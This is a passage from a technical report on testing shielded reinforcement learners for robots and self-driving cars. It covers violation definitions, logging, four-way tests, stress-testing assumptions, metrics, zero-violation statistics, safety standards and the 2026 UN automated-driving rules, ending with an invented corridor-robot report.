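| Thumm and colleagues, arm beside a person | None, in simulation | Reward only | Emergency stops in 2.5% of steps, reduced to about 0.25% | None |
| Dawood and colleagues, mobile robot | Nearly none, in simulation | Goals reached, shown only as curves | Not reported | None |
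| Thananjeyan and colleagues, surgical robot | Shown only as curves, plus 649 recorded steps beforehand | Shown only as curves | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shithil and Liu, USB insertion | 15 per session | 83% | A curve from one session | 9 |

Without the number of hours, readers can't calculate a violation rate. A surgical robot with three times as many successes per violation might still damage itself every few minutes. Without intervention counts, a team that wants to remove the shield later can't tell whether the policy became safe or the shield kept blocking its unsafe actions. The study of the arm beside a person has no unshielded run, so readers can't work out how much the shield hindered the arm. Only the USB study comes close to providing enough data for a break-even calculation, and it covers one task on one arm.

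The Crazyflie drone also flew only with policies that had finished learning in simulation. Shields with hard guarantees are rarely tested on physical systems at all. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 works and marked six as including physical experiments, two each with drones, cars and robot arms.

Krasowski and colleagues think that results from simple simulations will probably carry over to real machines, because engineers often describe a complicated machine with a simple model plus a term for disturbances. Engineers can then check that model against recordings of the real machine. This is a good argument for the safety guarantee, which depends only on whether the model covers everything the machine does. The argument is weaker for final performance, because a large disturbance term makes the shield stricter, and how much performance the policy loses as a result depends on the task.

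## Testing a shielded learner

Most of the robot studies above left out at least one figure that a buyer would need, and nobody can recover a count that was never logged. A team should therefore plan its tests before training starts. It should settle what counts as a violation, log everything from the first experiment, run the four-way test, change the shield's assumptions until the shield fails, and repeat the process with other random seeds.

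### Fixing what counts as a violation

A usable definition contains a threshold that a program can check in the log. In the Safety Gymnasium experiments of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the car's safety margin on the Goal task was

g(s) = distance to the nearest pillar or wall − 0.02 metres

and a violation occurred as soon as g fell below zero. A car that passed a pillar at 1 centimetre committed a violation without touching anything. With a clearance of 5 millimetres, the same drive would have counted as clean.

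The corridor robot's definition, contact with a person while the robot is moving, needs a threshold too. Wheel sensors rarely read exactly zero, so the team might define moving as faster than 0.05 metres per second. It also has to choose between counting events and counting time steps. If the robot pushes against someone for three seconds, at two time steps per second, it commits one violation by the first method and six by the second. Some studies in this report use the first method and others the second, which is one reason their counts are hard to compare. The team should write down its choices before it has any results, so that it can't pick the definition that makes the robot look best.

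### Logging from the first experiment

For every step, the log should record the state, the proposed action, the executed action, the shield's response time, and the policy and shield versions. With this data, the team can recompute any measure later, even if the definition of a violation changes.

Violations from building the shield belong in the log as well, in a column of their own. The Safety Gymnasium figures leave them out.

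The team should also record how often the machine met the danger being tested. Suppose the corridor robot makes 1,000 deliveries without touching anyone, but a person stands in its path during only 50 of them. Only those 50 deliveries test whether it avoids people.

### Running the four-way test

All four combinations of training and testing should begin from the same starting states. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this with their simulated drone, using states that the filter had certified as safe. Reusing the states makes small differences between policies easier to detect. Suppose the corridor robot's return has a standard deviation of 8 points across deliveries, mostly because some corridors are crowded. If two policies are each tested on 100 separate deliveries, the difference between their average returns has a standard error of 1.1 points. If both policies face the same 100 situations,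 and the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 2 points across those situations, the standard error is 0.2 points.

Tests that start only from certified states leave out situations in which the shield cannot guarantee safety, such as a person stepping out of a doorway half a metre ahead. The team should test these separately and report whether the machine at least reduces the speed of impact.

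The two cells with the shield off will usually need a simulator or padded dummies. Even if the shield will stay on, a team needs these cells to learn how the policy might behave when the shield fails. In Snake, the four policies scored almost alike behind the shield and very differently without it.

### Changing the assumptions until the shield fails

Testing a shielded learner in a simulated world that matches the shield's model mainly checks the software. The team should then make that world worse than the model assumes, one assumption at a time, until safety violations appear.

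At 1.2 metres per second, the corridor robot's shield keeps 1.6 metres clear, based on braking of at least 1.2 metres per second squared and a person walking at up to 1 metre per second. If the brakes manage only 1.0 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.92 metres and is 32 centimetres short. If the person instead walks at 1.5 metres per second, it needs 2.1 metres and is half a metre short. Either change may cause no contact in ordinary simulated traffic, because few people walk straight at a robot, so the test needs simulated people who do. The team then compares the point of failure with measurements from the real ward. If the shield first fails when braking drops to 1.1 metres per second squared, and the worst braking measured on the ward is 1.35, there is some margin.

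Combinations of problems also matter, since a wet floor can weaken braking while glare slows the sensors. Measured errors are a good starting point, including outliers like those that exceeded the Crazyflie filter's allowance.

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) changed the physics during training. A robot crossed a grid of 100 squares, 16 of them holes, and each command moved it one square. Partway through the 700 episodes, the floor became slippery and each command moved the robot two squares. The floor later returned to normal. The shield predicted the robot's next position with a small neural network, which it retrained after collecting 1,000 samples of unexpected movement.

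The shielded robot never fell into a hole while the predictions were right. It started falling in as soon as the floor changed, and kept doing so until the network had adapted. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues then added a safety margin around each hole that widens when predictions are wrong.

| Method | Unsafe states, average over 50 trials |
|---|---|
| No shield | 0.772% |
| Shield | 0.0156% |
| Shield with a widening margin | 0.00179% |

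These averages include the long first phase, when the shield's model was correct, so they understate the danger just after the change. In the third phase, after the floor returned to normal, the policy failed to converge in 2 of the 50 trials with the widening margin because the network had not updated properly. A stress test should therefore end by restoring the original conditions and checking that the machine recovers.

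### Repeating with other seeds

In the same experiment, 60 per cent of the trials with the widening margin had no unsafe states, so someone who ran a single trial would more likely than not have reported none. With five trials, the chance of seeing no unsafe states falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent.

Five training runs that all produce safe policies are weak evidence that a sixth will too. Even if 45 per cent of runs produced an unsafe policy, five safe ones in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time. Reports should give the result for every seed, or at least the worst result alongside the average. If the team picks the best of five policies for use, it has to test that policy again on new episodes, because part of its lead over the others was probably luck.

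### What to measure

Every measure has some way of looking good on a bad machine.

| Measure | What it reveals | How a bad machine can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative violations | Damage over the whole of training | It hardly moves |
| Return with the shield on | Performance of the complete system | It leaves all the safety to the shield |
| Intervention rate | Dependence on the shield | Its shield overlooks dangers |
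| Success rate | Whether it finishes its jobs | It takes far too long |
| Time lost per finished job | Delay caused by caution | It gives up on the slow jobs |
| Abandoned tasks | Jobs that it gives up | It waits forever instead of giving up |
| Smoothness of motion | Chattering and jerks | It crawls |
| Missed computing deadlines | A shield too slow for the machine | Its shield answers quickly and wrongly |

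A test report that gives cumulative violations should also give the number of steps, so that readers can work out the violations per step (the cost rate). If it gives time lost, it should also give the number of abandoned tasks, because abandoning slow tasks lowers the average time. For example, if 95 deliveries take 30 seconds each and five take 90, the average is 33 seconds. A robot that abandons those five averages 30 seconds and seems faster. The report should also include where the machine was when it abandoned a task, since an abandoned platoon manoeuvre leaves a car safely in its lane and an abandoned merge may not.

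The average computing time is of little use for judging whether the system meets its deadlines. The team needs to know the share of late answers, the longest delay, and what the machine did while it waited.

Measuring success rates can reveal problems with a shield that has a perfect safety record. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues cite a 2022 shield for a robot arm, based on the industrial-robot standard's rules on speed and distance. In simulation, the shield prevented every collision with a person, but the arm reached its goal only 65 per cent of the time.

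### Driving measures

Counting collisions and infractions, such as running a red light or leaving the lane, per kilometre makes trips of different lengths comparable. The team should separate collisions by severity and by whether the car caused them, and still publish the total. Progress is the share of the route the car completes and its average speed. Harsh braking, for example any deceleration above 4 metres per second squared, often comes from a shield that detects danger late.

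One event can also cause another. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, studied how a leading driving model failed on test routes in the CARLA simulator. Most infractions were collisions, and many of the timeouts and blocked cars resulted from an earlier collision. A team that counts these events separately will record the same failure two or three times, so it should mark which event came first.

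CARLA's usual driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. Suppose each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, and three cars each attempt 100 routes of 10 kilometres.

| Car | Collisions | Distance driven | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 km | 0 |
| Gives up halfway on 40 routes | 0 | 800 km | 80 |
| Finishes every route | 2 | 1,000 km | 99.2 |

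The parked car ties for the fewest collisions, with zero, but its collisions per kilometre are undefined because it never moved. The car with the best driving score hit something twice in 1,000 kilometres, a rate of 2,000 collisions per million kilometres, which nobody would accept on a public road. The middle car may be the most promising of the three, but a reader needs all the columns to see that.

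### Robot measures

Peak contact force matters more than the average, so the sensor has to be fast enough to record it. A sensor that takes 20 readings a second can miss a blow that lasts 10 milliseconds.

Separation distance says little about safety unless speed is also considered. A corridor robot standing still 20 centimetres from a nurse is harmless, but one approaching at 1.2 metres per second is already too close at 1.5 metres. The useful measure is the lowest value, during each delivery, of the distance available minus the distance needed to stop.

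Stops per hour show how often the fallback controller interrupts the work. The team should divide by hours in motion, because a robot that spends most of the day on its charger will otherwise seem to stop rarely. It also helps to record how long each stop lasts and whether someone had to restart the robot.

### What zero violations prove

If a violation has probability p in each independent episode, the chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

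(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 1,000 clean episodes, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. (The interval used earlier for the polished floor is two-sided, so its upper end is slightly higher, at 0.4 per cent.) If the corridor robot makes 100 deliveries a day, at a risk of 0.3 per cent it would hit someone about twice a week, and 1,000 clean deliveries can't rule that out.

The episodes must also be relevant and independent. If a person stood in the way in only 50 of the 1,000 deliveries, the upper limit for those encounters is 5.8 per cent. Running the same recorded scene 1,000 times through a simulator that always gives the same result counts as only one test.

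For driving, the chance of no event over K kilometres at a rate of r per kilometre is e^(−rK). Setting this to 0.05 gives

K ≈ 3/r.

A car therefore has to drive about 3 million kilometres without an event to show a rate below one event per million kilometres. The required distance rises to 4.7 million kilometres if one event occurs and to 6.3 million if two occur.

A car that meets the target can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one event per 2 million kilometres, half the target rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million kilometres without an event. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one event per 28 million kilometres.

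Deaths are far rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

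Fleets have since grown, and private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If all of them drove at RAND's pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about two months. But they belong to different companies and run different software, which the companies keep changing, and strictly speaking, miles driven under one policy don't count toward testing a new one.

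Developers now combine road mileage with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes what a safety case contains under the draft United Nations rules for automated driving. The maker lists the hazards, explains how the car deals with each, and supports every claim with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must also show that its simulations are credible. After launch, it monitors the fleet, reports safety-relevant events to the authorities and corrects its list of hazards.

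This makes the mileage problem manageable but doesn't eliminate it. Even a billion simulated kilometres can't test a car against a hazard missing from the simulator, so the first real estimate of how often very rare accidents happen still comes from cars already carrying passengers.

### What a proof adds

A proof about a shield covers every situation in the shield's model, including those that no test reached. If the shield is safe whatever the policy proposes, the proof also remains valid after the policy is updated, unlike road mileage collected with the old policy. This is a considerable advantage for a system that learns, because learning changes the policy.

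The proof holds only while the world behaves as the model assumes. In the slippery-floor experiment, a proof that assumed one-square moves would no longer have guaranteed safety once the robot began to move two. The proof may also not apply to the program running on the robot if a programmer made a mistake in translating the mathematics into code.

With a safety proof, the team can directly test the proof's assumptions about braking, walking speeds and sensor delays instead of waiting for rare collisions. Every stop on the ward supplies a new braking measurement. If the robot decelerated at 1.5 to 1.7 metres per second squared in all of 1,000 stops, the assumed minimum of 1.2 looks comfortably low. If several stops reached only 1.21, the team should worry, even though the proof has held so far and nobody has been hurt.

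A shield's assumptions should match the conditions in which the machine is allowed to work. Engineers call these conditions a car's operational design domain, which includes the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it is meant for. A shield proved safe only for dry roads needs a way to detect rain and end the trip.

### Standards for faults and for wrong assumptions

Functional safety deals with harm caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both grade a safety function by how reliable it has to be. At level 2 of the four levels in IEC 61508, a function that works continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three above, showing this by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one machine. Engineers instead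 calculate hardware failure rates from those of the components, add backups, and follow a strict process for writing and checking software. They also test the system by causing faults on purpose. For the corridor robot, the team could cover a sensor or halt the shield's program and check that the separate timer stops the robot.

Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues say that research on shielded learning, including their own, has focused on "nominal" safety, meaning correct decisions on working equipment, and has neglected hardware and software failures. They add that developers still have to make shielded learning conform to IEC 61508.

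A shield that assumes dry-road braking on a wet road can cause a crash even if every component works correctly. For cars, this problem falls under the safety of the intended functionality, which ISO 21448 (2022) covers. Developers following the standard look for conditions in which the design itself is inadequate, reduce the known ones, and search for unknown ones. One way to find such conditions is to change a shield's assumptions until it fails.

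The current standard for industrial robots is the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which has clearer functional-safety requirements than the 2011 edition and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. These robots can keep a distance from people that depends on the robot's speed, or limit the force and pressure of any contact. Both rules are easy to turn into a shield. The standard does not cover service robots used among the public, so the corridor robot would need a different one.

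### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two versions because the forum administers two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition. The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

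WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties under the rules. Makers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, credible test methods and continuous monitoring after deployment. Each car must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

The draft that Sidley describes sets no numerical limit for any of this. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This is close to the legal safety that many driving shields are meant to guarantee, but a shield's proof would be only one part of the safety case. Without numerical limits, the rules can cover very different designs, but each authority has to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk, and two authorities may well disagree about the same car. The FIA,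 the international motoring federation, said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM said roughly one month after adoption, while the secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP (in a report carried by The Korea Herald) that he expected January 2027. The two treaties may explain the difference. Either way, national law has to follow. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China is preparing mandatory standards based on the UN text for cars that drive themselves, with or without a human on call. Sidley says the UN vote doesn't change American law by itself. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026 the United States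 had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving.

### Learning after deployment

These rules suit a machine that doesn't change after approval. Functional-safety standards let a manufacturer change a safety function if it analyses the effect and verifies the result again. That is practical for two updates a year, but a shield that recalculates its limits after every 1,000 episodes would need a new verification each time, unless the manufacturer could prove in advance that every possible update was safe.

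Under the UN rules, makers are clearly expected to learn from their fleets, since monitoring feeds back into the list of hazards. But Sidley's account mentions no provision for a car to change its own policy while in use. The draft did contain some statement about artificial intelligence, because GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a request by carmakers' and suppliers' associations to clarify it. An official guide to interpreting the rules was still a draft, due before the working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A company that wants to train on the road should ask the approval authority first.

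The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning. It also requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and space. A fixed shield could enforce that limit while the policy keeps learning. If the shield also learns, the manufacturer will find it much harder to show that the machine complies.

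The simplest arrangement for most teams is to freeze both the policy and the shield during deployment. The machines collect data, and the team trains a new policy elsewhere and puts it through the whole test procedure before installing it.

### A reporting template

The report below is for the corridor robot, and its numbers are invented. In the final tests with the shield on, no delivery ended in contact, but the robot still shouldn't go into service because some people on the ward move almost twice as fast as its shield assumes.

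| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Corridor robot, policy 14, shield 3; both frozen in use |
| Violation | Contact with a person while the robot moves faster than 0.05 m/s; one count per event |
| Guarantee | No violation if braking is at least 1.2 m/s², people move at up to 1.0 m/s and the shield answers within 100 ms |
| Violations while building the shield | 14, all with a padded dummy |
| Training | Simulation, 5 seeds, 400,000 steps each |
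| Violations in training, by seed | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0; the shield answered late in the fourth run, and the team added a timer and repeated all final tests |
| Interventions in training | 22% of the first 10,000 steps, 1.4% of the last 10,000 |
| Final tests | Simulation, 1,000 deliveries per seed in each of the four cells, same starting states; averages, with the range over seeds in brackets |
| Trained with shield, shield on | Return 36.2 (35.4 to 36.9); 0 violations in 5,000 deliveries |
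| Trained with shield, shield off | Return 33.8 (27.1 to 36.0); 212 violations in 5,000 |
| Trained without shield, shield on | Return 31.2 (28.8 to 33.5); 0 violations in 5,000 |
| Trained without shield, shield off | Return 38.0 (37.2 to 38.6); 61 violations in 5,000 |
| Upper limit for the chosen policy, shield on | 0.3% per delivery (0 in 1,000); 1.4% per delivery with a person in the path (0 in 212) |
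| Success and abandoned tasks, shield on | 99.6% delivered; 0.4% abandoned, all beside a wall |
| Time lost per finished delivery | 1.2 seconds, compared with the unshielded policy |
| Interventions in use | 0.9 per delivery |
| Stops by the fallback controller | 2.1 per hour in motion, 4 seconds on average |
| Smallest spare stopping distance | 4 cm |
| Smoothness | 0.3 changes between speeding up and braking per delivery |
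| Missed deadlines | 3 in 315,000 steps; longest answer 140 ms; the timer braked each time |
| Braking | Assumed 1.2 m/s²; first contact in simulation at 1.1; lowest measured on the ward 1.35 |
| Walking speed | Assumed 1.0 m/s; first contact in simulation at 1.2; **fastest measured on the ward 1.9** |
| Decision | Not approved. Rebuild the shield for people moving at 2.0 m/s, which raises the clear floor needed at 1.2 m/s from 1.6 to 2.6 metres, then retrain and repeat every test |
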